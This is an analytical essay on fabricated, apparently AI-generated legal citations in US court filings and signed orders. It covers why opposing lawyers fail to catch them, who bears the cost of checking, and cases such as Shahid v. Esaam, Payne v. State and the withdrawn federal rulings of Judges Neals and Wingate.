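Government lawyers, who do not bill their client by the hour, have missed fabrications too. *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (EDRM, 2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, a noncitizen's challenge to the denial of a visa waiver, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided in March 2026. The opening brief, written by a former chief immigration judge, cited two non-existent cases and contained a false quotation. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*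 (Bott, 2026) reports that she denied using AI and that the court found her denial plausible, so the source of the errors is uncertain. The judges admonished her and added that the failure of the government's lawyers to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

Two months later the same court dealt with a worse brief in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*. About half the cases the brief cited either did not exist or came from different courts than it claimed. UIC Law Library reports that the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, and suggested that its own brief would have been stronger if it had.

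When a case has several defendants, each one's lawyer may concentrate on only part of the opposing brief. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who had tripped on a loose brick sued both a landowner and the city. While preparing for the hearing, the appeal judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in her brief and ten more that it misrepresented. They asked both defendants' lawyers why they had not raised the problem. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but had concentrated on the part about the city. That was efficient for her client, but if the landowner's lawyer worked the same way, nobody was responsible for checking the whole brief.

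Lawyers can also miss a fabrication because it supports a correct statement of law. Lacey's lawyers and the city's lead lawyer in *Withers* both argued in their defence that genuine cases would have supported the same points. Neither judge accepted this as an excuse, but if the lawyers were right about the law, an experienced opponent would have seen nothing suspicious in those points. Lawyers usually look up a citation when they want to dispute the claim attached to it. When the claim is familiar and true, they can concede it without checking the citation, and the invented case reaches the judge.

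### A duty without a clear rule

The judges in *Landberg* told the defendants' lawyers that, as officers of the court, they had a responsibility to report fabrications, but a rule requiring them to search for fabrications is hard to find. UIC Law Library explains that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about, but have no general duty to investigate what their opponents file. The Chicago court's own rule, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Seventh Circuit Update*, forbids lawyers to "knowingly" misquote or miscite authorities, so a lawyer who fails to notice someone else's invented case has not broken it. The National Law Review likewise reads *Dec* as encouraging vigilance without creating a formal duty to check an opponent's work.

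Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, bases the obligation on Model Rule 1.3, which requires lawyers to represent their clients diligently. This basis is plausible but limited, because the duty is to the client, and a client with a winning argument may be better off if the lawyer doesn't spend five hours reading irrelevant cases. A duty to the court would apply even when checking didn't help the client, which seems to be what the *Landberg* judges had in mind. If courts want such a duty, they will probably have to write it down and accept that clients will pay for it.

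So far, lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrication have usually faced criticism or lost money. A member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee told the ABA Journal that these lawyers may not face sanctions, but a disappointed judge may not give them what they ask for. A California appeal court was harsher in *Torres Campos v. Munoz* in March 2026, after the trial court had also missed the fabrications.

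### When checking pays

Lawyers who catch fabrications early have done considerably better. Most of the outcomes below come from Barago's survey of recent decisions.

| Case | Who noticed first | What the other lawyers received | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. Honl*, Oregon, 2026 | Opposing counsel | Just over $8,000 in fees | Barago |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, Arizona, 2026 | Opposing counsel | Fees for finding the fabrications and seeking sanctions | Barago |
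| *Support Community v. MPH International*, California, 2025 | Opposing counsel | Fees for part of the work on the errors | Barago |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, New York, 2026 | Two defendants | Nothing for a third defendant who joined in later | Barago |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, 2025 | The court | Nothing | Barago |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, 2025 | The special master | $5,000 of almost $25,000 in fees | U.S. District Court for the Central District of California |

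Whether opposing lawyers recover money for catching fabrications depends heavily on timing and paperwork. In *Williams* the opponents pointed out the fabrications in the opening brief and supported their claim with a detailed billing statement. The third defendant in *Jimenez-Fogarty* raised the fake cases only after the other defendants had noted them and the court had demanded an explanation. Its own reply had not mentioned them, and it had no evidence of hours spent on them. *Lacey* is the exception, because State Farm's lawyers received some money without having caught anything. Wilner chose the figure to deter others and said full compensation was unnecessary.

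Catching a fabrication can also improve a party's position in the case itself. In *Support Community*, the defendant wanted to withdraw a request for summary judgment that contained invented cases. The court let it refile without those citations but did not let it add new authorities or arguments. The plaintiff therefore faced a weaker brief than it might have if the defendant had cited real cases from the start.

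In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York trademark case, Affable's request to dismiss the suit contained 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. Barago reports that the lawyer who noticed represented Top Experience, another defendant. That lawyer first wrote privately to Affable's lawyer, listing the errors, and told the court when nothing happened. Affable's lawyer then cited more fake cases in response to the court's show-cause order. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on its defence. Barago writes that Top's lawyer may apply for fees, whereas NYSBA reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers may.

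*Flycatcher* is weak evidence for adversarial checking, since the person who caught the errors was nominally on the same side. The default judgment was mostly a punishment for how Affable's lawyer behaved after the errors were discovered. The other side gains much less when a lawyer apologises and corrects the brief at once.

### Who pays for looking

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, so a client whose lawyer checks an opponent's citations pays for the checking unless a court makes an exception. Rule 11 provides one, but it gives the filer 21 days to withdraw a bad brief and avoid the sanctions request, and the lawyer who found the problem may then recover nothing. As Lacey's lawyers pointed out in their defence, Rule 11 also allows an award of legal fees only when a party has asked for sanctions. If the court discovers the fabrication itself, it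 must use some other power to compensate the opponent, as Wilner did.

Even generous fee awards cannot pay for routine checking. Suppose, hypothetically, that a full cite-check of a brief with 25 citations takes five hours at $300 an hour, or $1,500, and that one brief in every 100 contains a fabrication. Checking all 100 to find it would cost $150,000. A court might order the lawyer who filed the bad brief to pay for the check that exposed it, but nobody would reimburse the other 99 checks.

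More generally, let C be the cost of a check, p the share of briefs with fabrications and V what a discovery is worth to the client apart from fees. If every check succeeds and the court always reimburses the successful ones, checking is worthwhile on average when:

p × V > (1 − p) × C

With p at 1%, V must be at least 99 times C. For the full check that is $148,500, which only a large case would justify. But a lawyer who only checks whether the 25 cases exist might need a minute for each, at a total cost of $125. The discovery then has to be worth only $12,375, an amount easily at stake in an ordinary lawsuit.

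The calculation leaves out a good deal. Lawyers have to read the most important cases anyway to answer them, so checking those adds little cost. They also tend to check citations that look wrong, for which p is higher. Still, the calculation suggests that opposing counsel have a sensible financial reason to look for invented cases but often lack one to look for misstated holdings. It also fits *Noland*, where *Le Francois* settled the main argument, so V was close to zero. Judges who refuse fees to inattentive lawyers are trying to change this calculation, but the incentive is weak because a lawyer would have to check 100 cases to protect an award that would arise in only one of them.

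### Opponents without a lawyer

Checking citations is mostly harder for a self-represented opponent. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can look up 25 cases in less than half an hour. Someone relying on free databases cannot easily tell a fake case from a genuine one that the databases lack, and misstated holdings are harder still to recognise without legal training. NYSBA quotes the Mississippi court in *Billups* as saying that AI-written legal fiction takes much longer to answer than to create, and the parties in that case had lawyers.

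Self-represented litigants also have less to gain from catching a fabrication. They have paid no lawyer, so they usually have no legal fees to recover. They may not know that Rule 11 lets them ask for sanctions, or how to do so. They might also hesitate to tell a judge that a professional's citation is fake when their only evidence is an empty search result. None of the decisions in Barago's article resulted from an unrepresented opponent catching a fabrication. Her readers are lawyers, so this is weak evidence about how often it happens. Still, a lawyer who files fabrications against a self-represented litigant probably faces little scrutiny before the papers reach chambers.

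### Does the adversary system catch fabrications by itself?

Common-law courts rely on opposing parties to expose the weaknesses in each other's arguments, but this does not reliably expose fabrications. In *Noland*, *Dec*, *Perez-Castillo*, *Landberg* and *Withers*, judges were the first to find them, even though the other side had a competent lawyer and a chance to respond. The parties whose briefs contained the fabrications ranged from a leasing agent to a noncitizen facing the federal government, and several of the lawyers who noticed nothing represented government bodies.

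Opposing counsel do catch many fabrications, and they are often the first to do so. They caught errors in *Mata*, *Williams*, *Montes*, *Support Community*, *Jimenez-Fogarty* and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, where lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner reported the errors. NYSBA adds *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure case in which the bank's lawyer found six invented cases in an opening brief.

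These lists cannot show how often opposing lawyers catch fabrications, because Barago and the others chose their cases to make a point about lawyers' diligence. The lists also omit fabrications that filers quietly withdrew, which makes opponents look less effective than they are, and those that nobody caught, which makes them look more effective. The decisions do establish that a represented opponent's silence is poor evidence that the citations are sound.

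Lawyers caught citing invented cases do not always stop, either. After the bank's lawyer in *LeTennier* identified the six invented cases, the borrower's lawyer went on to cite more, even in a reply that acknowledged "a serious error". He cited 23 in total, and the court fined him $5,000 for them. A judge who assumed that the first objection had dealt with the problem would have missed most of the fabrications.

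Sometimes opposing lawyers have no chance to check a filing before a decision. In *Lacey*, this was because both sides had to file at the same time. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion asked for some of its relief *ex parte*, meaning before the other side had been heard, because the liquidators feared that assets would disappear. A judge who grants such a request has only one party's account of the law. Dietderich learned of the errors on the evening of 16 April, a week after his firm had asked for emergency orders.

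## How does one party's fabrication end up in an order the judge signs?

A fabrication that both sides' lawyers miss is still only part of an argument until a judge relies on it. In *Lacey*, the special master nearly relied on fabricated citations in an order he was writing himself. A fabrication can enter a ruling more directly in the many courts where one party's lawyer writes a draft, called a proposed order, for the judge to sign. If the judge signs it without checking the citations, an invented case from that party's brief can end up in the court's stated reasons.

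### From the winner's brief to the judge's signature

Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a post on a legal blog. They do this mainly to save time. State trial judges generally have heavier caseloads and fewer law clerks than federal judges, and some have no clerk. A routine order, such as one that moves a hearing date, takes a few minutes to write. A reasoned order on a disputed motion can take many hours because it must set out the facts, state the legal rules with citations and apply them to the facts. The winning lawyer has already done most of this work in the brief.

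The judge typically reads the briefs, hears the argument and tells the winner to prepare an order, or asks both sides for drafts before deciding. The drafting lawyer reuses the legal part of the brief, rewrites its arguments as conclusions of the court and emails the draft to chambers. The judge can edit it, reject it or sign it as it is. Once the judge signs it, the draft becomes the court's own decision, and often the only sign of who wrote it is a line naming the lawyer.

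The signature changes how later readers treat the text. Readers know that a brief argues one side's case, but an order binds the parties, and an appeal court normally presumes that the judge who signed it followed the law. Before signing, a judge who compares the draft with the winner's brief may be reassured to see the same cases in both, but this is weak evidence that the citations are accurate when the same lawyer wrote both documents.

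### *Shahid v. Esaam*

The Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed such an order in a divorce case in June 2025. Sufyan Esaam had filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publishing a notice instead of having papers delivered to her. Georgia allows this only after a diligent search for the other person. The trial court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas after the couple separated and that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

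In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) traced both cases to Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch. She had cited them in her response to Shahid's request, and the order named her as the person who prepared it. None of the seven cases in her response appears to exist, so looking up the reference number of any one of them would have exposed the problem. A search by name might not have, because one of the seven was a "Reynolds v. Reynolds" from 2008, and Shahid had relied on a real Georgia decision of the same name from 2015.

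Shahid pointed out the two invented cases when she asked for permission to appeal, and again in her appeal brief. Lynch did not respond. Of the 15 case citations in Lynch's own brief, seven were apparently to fictitious cases, and four were to real cases unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support. She used one of the fictitious cases to ask that Shahid's side pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal, although Georgia's courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute she cited does not allow this.

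The court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose, payable to Shahid. It suspected that AI had written the filings but made no finding about that or about who had put the two cases into the order.

The fabrications alone did not show that Shahid should win, and her appeal had a serious weakness because she had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without a transcript, an appeal court usually presumes that the evidence supported the ruling. Watkins held that the two non-existent cases rebutted this presumption because they were a defect visible on the face of the order. The appeal court could neither trust the ruling nor review it properly, so it vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. If Shahid had not looked up the cases, the presumption would probably have protected a decision that rested partly on invented law.

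### *Payne v. State*

In a murder case about ten weeks after *Shahid*, a judge in another Georgia court signed an order with many more false citations. In May 2019, Hannah Payne saw a driver, Kenneth Herring, leave the scene of a minor collision, followed him and shot him dead. A jury convicted her in 2023, and she is serving life in prison plus 13 years. Her new lawyers asked for another trial, arguing that her first lawyer should have defended the shooting under Georgia's old citizen's arrest law.

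Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request. She used AI software to draft her briefs and later the proposed order. She admitted to the Georgia Supreme Court that she had included the citations in these documents without independent verification, according to Justice Land (2026) in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*. Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* reports that she had wanted to give "a more detailed explanation of the relevant legal principles".

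The trial court heard the request on 6 August 2025 and denied it on 12 September in a 33-page order, according to The Initial Report's newsletter article *When False Law Became a Court Order* (2026). Leslie had emailed her draft of the order to the court and to its staff attorney, a lawyer who works for the judges. The staff attorney acknowledged receiving it, according to *Appellant's Motion for Direct Supplemental Production* (2026), which Fleischman and Steel filed as Payne's lawyers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Judge Jewel Scott then signed the order as Leslie had drafted it. Land wrote only that Leslie had "largely prepared" it. Any edits Scott made left the false citations in.

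The Supreme Court first asked about nine citations in the order that were misattributed or were to non-existent cases. Leslie then identified 12 more bad citations in her trial-court briefs. One of them, *Bryant v. State*, appears not to exist and was also in the order. The justices found another bad citation, *Hamm v. State*, a real case that does not support the point it was cited for. In all, the State's trial-court papers contained at least 22 bad citations, and at least 11 of them ended up in Scott's order.

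Payne appealed, and Leslie's brief to the Supreme Court contained more errors. She later withdrew nine authorities from it, including citations that matched no existing precedent and quotations that did not match the opinions. By then the fabrications had gone through two rounds of briefing and a signed decision without anyone objecting.

Chief Justice Nels Peterson raised the faulty citations at the end of the oral argument on 18 March 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (2026) reports that he counted at least five citations to non-existent cases and at least five more that did not support their points, "including three quotations that don't exist". He asked Leslie whether they had been in the draft she gave the trial judge. She said she did not believe so, and added, "That order was revised." Peterson replied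 that her brief opposing a new trial had contained the same material.

Two days later the court ordered the State to produce the draft and all its communications with the trial court about it, because the signed order alone did not show whether Leslie or the judge had introduced the citations. Leslie's affidavit of 27 March resolved this. In it she also argued that valid precedent supported the State's position, which "did not depend solely" on the false citations. She may have been right about the law, but the Supreme Court never reached that question because the errors had "sidetracked" it from the merits of Payne's appeal.

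On 5 May the court admonished Leslie, barred her from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal training before she could return. It vacated Scott's order and sent the case back for a new one, which neither side's lawyers may write. It did not forbid proposed orders in other cases, but it "strongly" encouraged trial judges to review them carefully, keeping in mind that AI may have helped write them.

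All the justices agreed on that, but they divided over the court's decision to also admonish the Clayton County District Attorney's Office. Justice Shawn Ellen LaGrua, joined by Justice Verda Colvin, accepted that the District Attorney, Tasha Mosley, had her name on the briefs and bore ultimate responsibility for her staff. But LaGrua thought the head of an office has to be able to trust lawyers who have sworn to do their jobs properly. She also credited Mosley with acting quickly. In a letter apologising to the court, Mosley (2026) had reported that her office had suspended Leslie and filed a grievance against her with the State Bar. The majority answered that it was blaming the office and not Mosley personally, because Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf.

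The majority seems right about the office, even if one sympathises with Mosley. Her letter promised to expand the office's internet and social media policies "to specifically address" AI, though according to the Initial Report she had told a television station that there was already a clear policy against using it. But even a clear ban would not have caught fabricated citations from a prosecutor who ignored it. Leslie promised safeguards that included having a second lawyer or a qualified staff member review citations, so the office probably did not do this routinely before. LaGrua's argument about trust is also much like LoDuca's in *Mata*.

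### *Henry County Schools v. Grant*

Five weeks after *Payne*, the Georgia Court of Appeals described another flawed order. *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that it came from three race discrimination suits that Black former principals brought against a school district. The trial court had ruled for the principals, and their lawyer had drafted the order.

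Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* quotes at length the appeal court's list of errors, which goes well beyond fake citations. The trial court's order relied on at least one hallucinated case and misquoted real ones. It also used federal rules on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination and ignored binding Georgia precedent. The appeal court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had submitted such an order and "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of the errors.

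These other errors matter because looking up case names would not have revealed most of them. A judge who knew the relevant Georgia law, or who had written the order from scratch, would have been much more likely to notice that the draft used the wrong legal rules. The appeals court decided for itself that the district was immune from some of the claims, so the principals lost part of what they had won through their lawyer's draft.

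An appeal takes much longer than five weeks, so the trial judge in *Grant* must have signed the order before the Supreme Court issued its warning in *Payne*. *Grant* is therefore not evidence that trial judges ignored that warning. *Payne* is slightly stronger evidence of a judge ignoring a warning, since Scott signed that order after the Court of Appeals had published *Shahid*. But *Shahid* contained no direct advice to trial judges about proposed orders, and Scott may never have read it.

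### Who could have caught the errors

In all three cases several people had a chance to catch the errors before the judge signed, and nobody did.

| Reader | *Shahid* | *Payne* | *Grant* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer named as drafter | Lynch had cited both invented cases in an earlier filing | Leslie did not verify the AI's citations | The principals' lawyer submitted the draft |
| Drafter's office | No colleague mentioned | The District Attorney's name was on the briefs | No colleague mentioned |
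| Opposing side | Shahid caught both cases after the ruling | The defence lawyer noticed nothing | Unclear whether the district objected |
| Trial court | Judge signed | Staff attorney received the draft, Scott signed it | Judge signed and missed every error |
| Appeal court | Confirmed Shahid's complaint and found more bad citations | Found the errors itself | Listed the errors in its decision |

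Shahid's side was the only opponent known to have caught a fabrication. She may have had more reason to check the order than Lynch's earlier response, because a citation in a ruling against her was an obvious thing to challenge on appeal. Andrew Fleischman, who argued the appeal in *Payne*, had the same reason to check, but he told the justices that he had not noticed the false cases. After going back to the filings, he said there was "no question" that AI had produced them, so they were apparently not hard to recognise once he was looking.

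The judges had less reason than the losing parties to be suspicious. A judge who asks the winner for a draft has usually decided the case already and may read the draft mainly to see whether it reaches the right result. Invented cases that support that result rarely look out of place. The judge may also assume the other side would have objected to a fake case when it first appeared in a brief, while that side's lawyer assumes chambers checks whatever the judge signs. None of the three decisions includes an account from the trial judge, so this explanation is partly guesswork.

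All three orders came to light only because the losing side appealed, and many litigants can't afford an appeal or don't expect to win one. When Volokh wrote about *Shahid*, he had never before seen a court acknowledge that a judge had included an AI-hallucinated citation. By June 2026, Berman was calling the pattern "nothing new", and it had also appeared in California in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*. These are too few cases to estimate how common the problem is, in Georgia or anywhere else.

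### Should the winning lawyer write the order?

Judges were criticising this practice long before lawyers had AI. In a 1964 antitrust case, *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas*, the US Supreme Court quoted Judge J. Skelly Wright's advice to judges to avoid "simply signing what some lawyer puts under your nose". Wright expected lawyers to state their own side as strongly as they could. An order written that way would do little to help an appeal court understand why the judge had decided as he did.

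The leading decision on the subject is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A federal trial judge in North Carolina had found that the city denied Phyllis Anderson the job of recreation director because she was a woman. He explained his decision in a short memorandum, asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings and gave the city a chance to object to them. He then wrote his own version, which drew on the draft without copying all of it. An appeals court disapproved of this method, examined the evidence closely and reversed his decision.

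The Supreme Court restored it. The justices acknowledged the danger of "overreaching and exaggeration" when lawyers draft findings after learning that they have won. But they held that findings remain the court's own even if the judge copies them word for word. An appeal court may therefore overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous, the same standard that applies to findings the judge wrote.

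*Anderson* gives only limited protection to an order that cites invented cases. Its rule concerns findings of fact, such as why the city chose another candidate, on which appeal courts defer to the judge who heard the witnesses. Appeal courts decide questions of law for themselves, so they don't have to accept an invented precedent just because a judge signed the order citing it. The judge in *Anderson* also did much more than sign a draft. He wrote down his reasons before he saw it, the losing side could criticise it, and he rewrote it.

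An earlier Georgia case shows what can happen without those precautions. In *Jefferson v. Upton*, a death-penalty case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2010, a state judge had privately asked the prosecution's lawyers to draft his order, then signed their text, which apparently recounted evidence from a witness who did not exist. The justices repeated their earlier criticism of the practice and sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether the order's findings deserved deference. No chatbot was involved, so the risk that a judge will sign a fabrication did not begin with AI.

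AI makes the older criticism more serious. Critics such as Wright worried mainly about slanted drafts, which a judge can correct for after reading both sides' briefs. But reading both briefs won't expose an invented case that the opponent hasn't mentioned. AI also makes long drafts quick to produce. Leslie used it to explain the law in more detail, so the order had more citations than a shorter explanation would have needed. Each extra citation takes the judge as long to check as it did before, even if adding it took the drafter almost no effort.

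Defenders of the practice can reply that if judges had to write every reasoned order themselves, people would wait longer for decisions, and some judges might give shorter reasons or none. The winning lawyer also knows the case well and has an interest in an order that will survive an appeal. These are reasonable points, but the last one helped little here. Esaam, the State and the principals all lost rulings that their own lawyers had drafted, apparently because the lawyers didn't know the drafts contained fake citations.

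Saving time is a much better reason to ask lawyers for draft orders than to sign them unchecked. Suppose chambers needs ten hours to write an order with 25 citations and one hour to edit a lawyer's draft. At the speeds assumed earlier for opposing counsel, confirming that the cases exist would add 25 minutes, and a full cite-check would add five hours. Using the draft would still save more than eight and a half hours with the quick check and four hours with the full one. The quick check would probably have exposed the orders in *Shahid* and *Payne*, but not most of the errors in *Grant*.

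If an order with a fake case takes everyone involved 100 hours of appeals and new hearings, the quick 25-minute check saves time overall as long as more than about one draft in 240 contains a fake case that the check would catch. But the judge who skips the check bears few of those hours, which fall mostly on the appeal court and the parties. Shahid won the right to a new hearing 20 months after she first asked the court to reopen her divorce. Payne spent almost eight months appealing an order that the Supreme Court then cancelled without deciding whether she should have a new trial. Fleischman complained to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that his client would spend more time in prison because of the State's mistake.

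Georgia's courts have kept proposed orders but put more of the burden on the people who draft them. Eleven days after *Shahid*, Judge Schwall's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025) set rules for AI use in his Fulton County division that expressly cover proposed orders as well as briefs. Judge Emadi's standing order of the same title (2026) did the same for another division of that court in July 2026. The Cherokee County Superior Court later required anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing to disclose it and certify that the citations are accurate. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reported that the court's judges gave *Payne* as a reason. Leslie was already responsible for the accuracy of her filings under the Supreme Court's rules, so such a certificate would mostly have reminded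 her of that duty.

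## How do fabrications get into orders written in the judge's own chambers?

Law clerks and interns use AI too, so fabrications could still get into orders if judges' own staff wrote every decision instead of relying on lawyers' proposed orders. On 23 July 2025 two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained fabrications. Each later explained that someone in chambers had used a chatbot. In both cases lawyers for the losing side had pointed out the errors.

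### From a clerk's draft to the docket

A federal trial judge usually has a few law clerks, and many judges also take law students as interns. Once the parties have filed their briefs, the judge gives the case to a clerk, often with some indication of the likely result. The clerk, or an intern, researches the law and writes a draft. Somebody then cite-checks it, which includes comparing its statements about the case with the record (the papers and evidence the parties have filed). The judge edits and approves the text. Court staff then enter it on the docket, the official list of everything filed in the case, and the parties see it.

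Nobody outside the court normally reads the draft before that last step. An opponent can object to a lawyer's brief before the judge rules, but the parties usually don't see an opinion until the court has issued it.

The two judges explained what went wrong in letters to the head of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) both wrote that every draft in their chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, which their clerks double-check, but that an early draft had reached the docket without this review. The letters are the best evidence available, but they are not quite independent. They are dated a day apart and share some sentences almost word for word, which suggests that the judges worked from common advice.

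### The *CorMedix* opinion

Investors sued the drug company CorMedix, claiming that it had lied about one of its products. The company asked Judge Julien Neals to dismiss the case, and he refused in an opinion dated 30 June 2025. Three weeks later one of the company's lawyers, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to him about errors in the opinion.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised the complaints in a letter to Neals that October. According to Grassley (2025), the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in the cited sources, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to court decisions that did not contain them, and said courts had refused to dismiss lawsuits that they had in fact dismissed. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*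 reports that the letter listed three decisions with misstated outcomes or holdings, including *Dang v. Amarin* (2024).

These errors were serious because a judge deciding whether a company misled investors has to know what the company told them. The misstated outcomes also made the investors' position look stronger by suggesting that other courts had let similar suits continue.

Neals had the opinion removed from the docket the day after Lichtman's letter. By then it had been public for more than three weeks. On 19 August he issued a new opinion, which again refused to dismiss the suit.

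In his own letter, Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. He had already banned generative AI for researching or drafting opinions, but had told his staff only orally. The intern's law school also had a strict ban, and later told him the student had broken it. Neals has since put his policy in writing and added to his review process. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but it might not have stopped a student who was ignoring the law school's policy.

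Neals did not explain who docketed the draft or whether he had read it. Grassley had asked for the cause of each error, and Neals gave one explanation for all of them. Legal research could account for the false quotations from court decisions, but it is a less obvious source for the invented statements attributed to the company. His account does show that several levels of review protect an opinion only if staff cannot docket it before those reviews are finished.

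### The Mississippi restraining order

The other ruling concerned House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued to stop it. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency measure.

In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, listed the order's errors in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) and *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) describe the opinion in detail.

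| What the order contained | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| 11 plaintiffs who were never parties | The list of parties |
| Two officials named as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles | The list of parties |
| Declarations (sworn written statements) from four people | The evidence on the docket |
| A claim that three universities or colleges had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law | The evidence on the docket |
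| Four phrases supposedly quoted from the law | A word search of the law |
| *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeal decision | A search of a legal database |

The false plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. The phrases that do not appear in the law included "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". The appeal judges wrote that the people who supposedly made the four declarations "may not even exist". A reader without legal training could have found most of these errors, but software that only looks up court decisions could have caught just one, *Cousins*.

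The citation to *Cousins* was the error that survived the correction. Mississippi's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not object. The motion's opening summary of the errors, quoted by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks judges' rules on AI, lists the wrong parties, the unsupported allegations, the misquoted law and the missing declarations, but no invented case. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, also dated 20 July, which still cited *Cousins*. The newspaper Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) noted that no case appears to exist under that name or at that reference. Much the same happened with the corrected brief in *Lacey*.

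ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the state asked Wingate to explain the errors and put the original order back on the docket. The state argued that the Fifth Circuit would need a complete record for any appeal, according to News From The States. Wingate refused on 1 August and blamed clerical errors. "No further explanation is warranted," he wrote, as quoted in ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The original order remained available only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

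Wingate explained in October, after Grassley wrote to him, that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public information on the docket. He said the draft had then reached the docket without the usual review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". He had removed the order because he did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite a flawed draft. He accepted that verifying the cases in his orders was his job. By then he had arranged for a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reached him, and for staff to attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case.

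This explanation is plausible for the first order but less plausible for its replacement. If chambers already had a finished and reviewed version, Wingate could have docketed it on 23 July. The version he docketed instead cited a case that nobody could have found on Westlaw, so either his staff skipped the cite-check again or the check missed an invented case. He did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although reporters had questioned it almost three months earlier.

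He also explained that by "clerical" he had meant failures to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. That distinction is hard to maintain for an order that misquotes the law it blocks, because a court cannot judge whether a law is constitutional without knowing what it says.

### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

Wingate later replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which usually blocks a law until the court has decided the case. Mississippi appealed, and at the hearing one appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

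On 22 October 2026 the court vacated the injunction and ordered the Mississippi district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Arrington reports that the Fifth Circuit treats reassignment as an extraordinary step and has two tests for when to order it. Smith found that this case met both. One colleague joined his whole opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the outcome, so only two of the three judges backed the criticism of Wingate.

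It is hard to tell how much the fabrications contributed to the result. According to Robinson, the fabrications were in the restraining order and the non-existent case was in its corrected version, but the court vacated the later injunction. Smith's opinion also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, and that alone could have been enough to overturn the injunction. Choosing a new judge is more clearly a response to how Wingate had handled the case.

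With a new judge on the case, the appeal court also doesn't have to answer the question it raised at the hearing, which was whether the fake citation affected the decision. A judge may decide on a result and leave the citations to a clerk, in which case a fake one changes nothing. But a judge may also find the fake persuasive, and an appeal court cannot easily tell which happened.

The judges did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and they did not penalise Wingate. Williams (2026) reports in *Mississippi DEI ban in public schools can take effect after Fifth Circuit* that parts of the law can now take effect. The plaintiffs have therefore lost the protection they won 15 months earlier, although they can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal. Nothing suggests that they or their lawyers were involved in the fabrications.

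### The Senate asks for an explanation

The public knows about the intern and the law clerk mostly because of Grassley. On 6 October 2025 he asked both judges which AI tools their staff had used, how they had reviewed the rulings and why they had removed the originals from the docket. He also asked them to restore the originals. Both judges answered his questions about AI, but neither agreed to restore the withdrawn ruling. They wrote that the courts' clerks would keep copies under the normal records rules.

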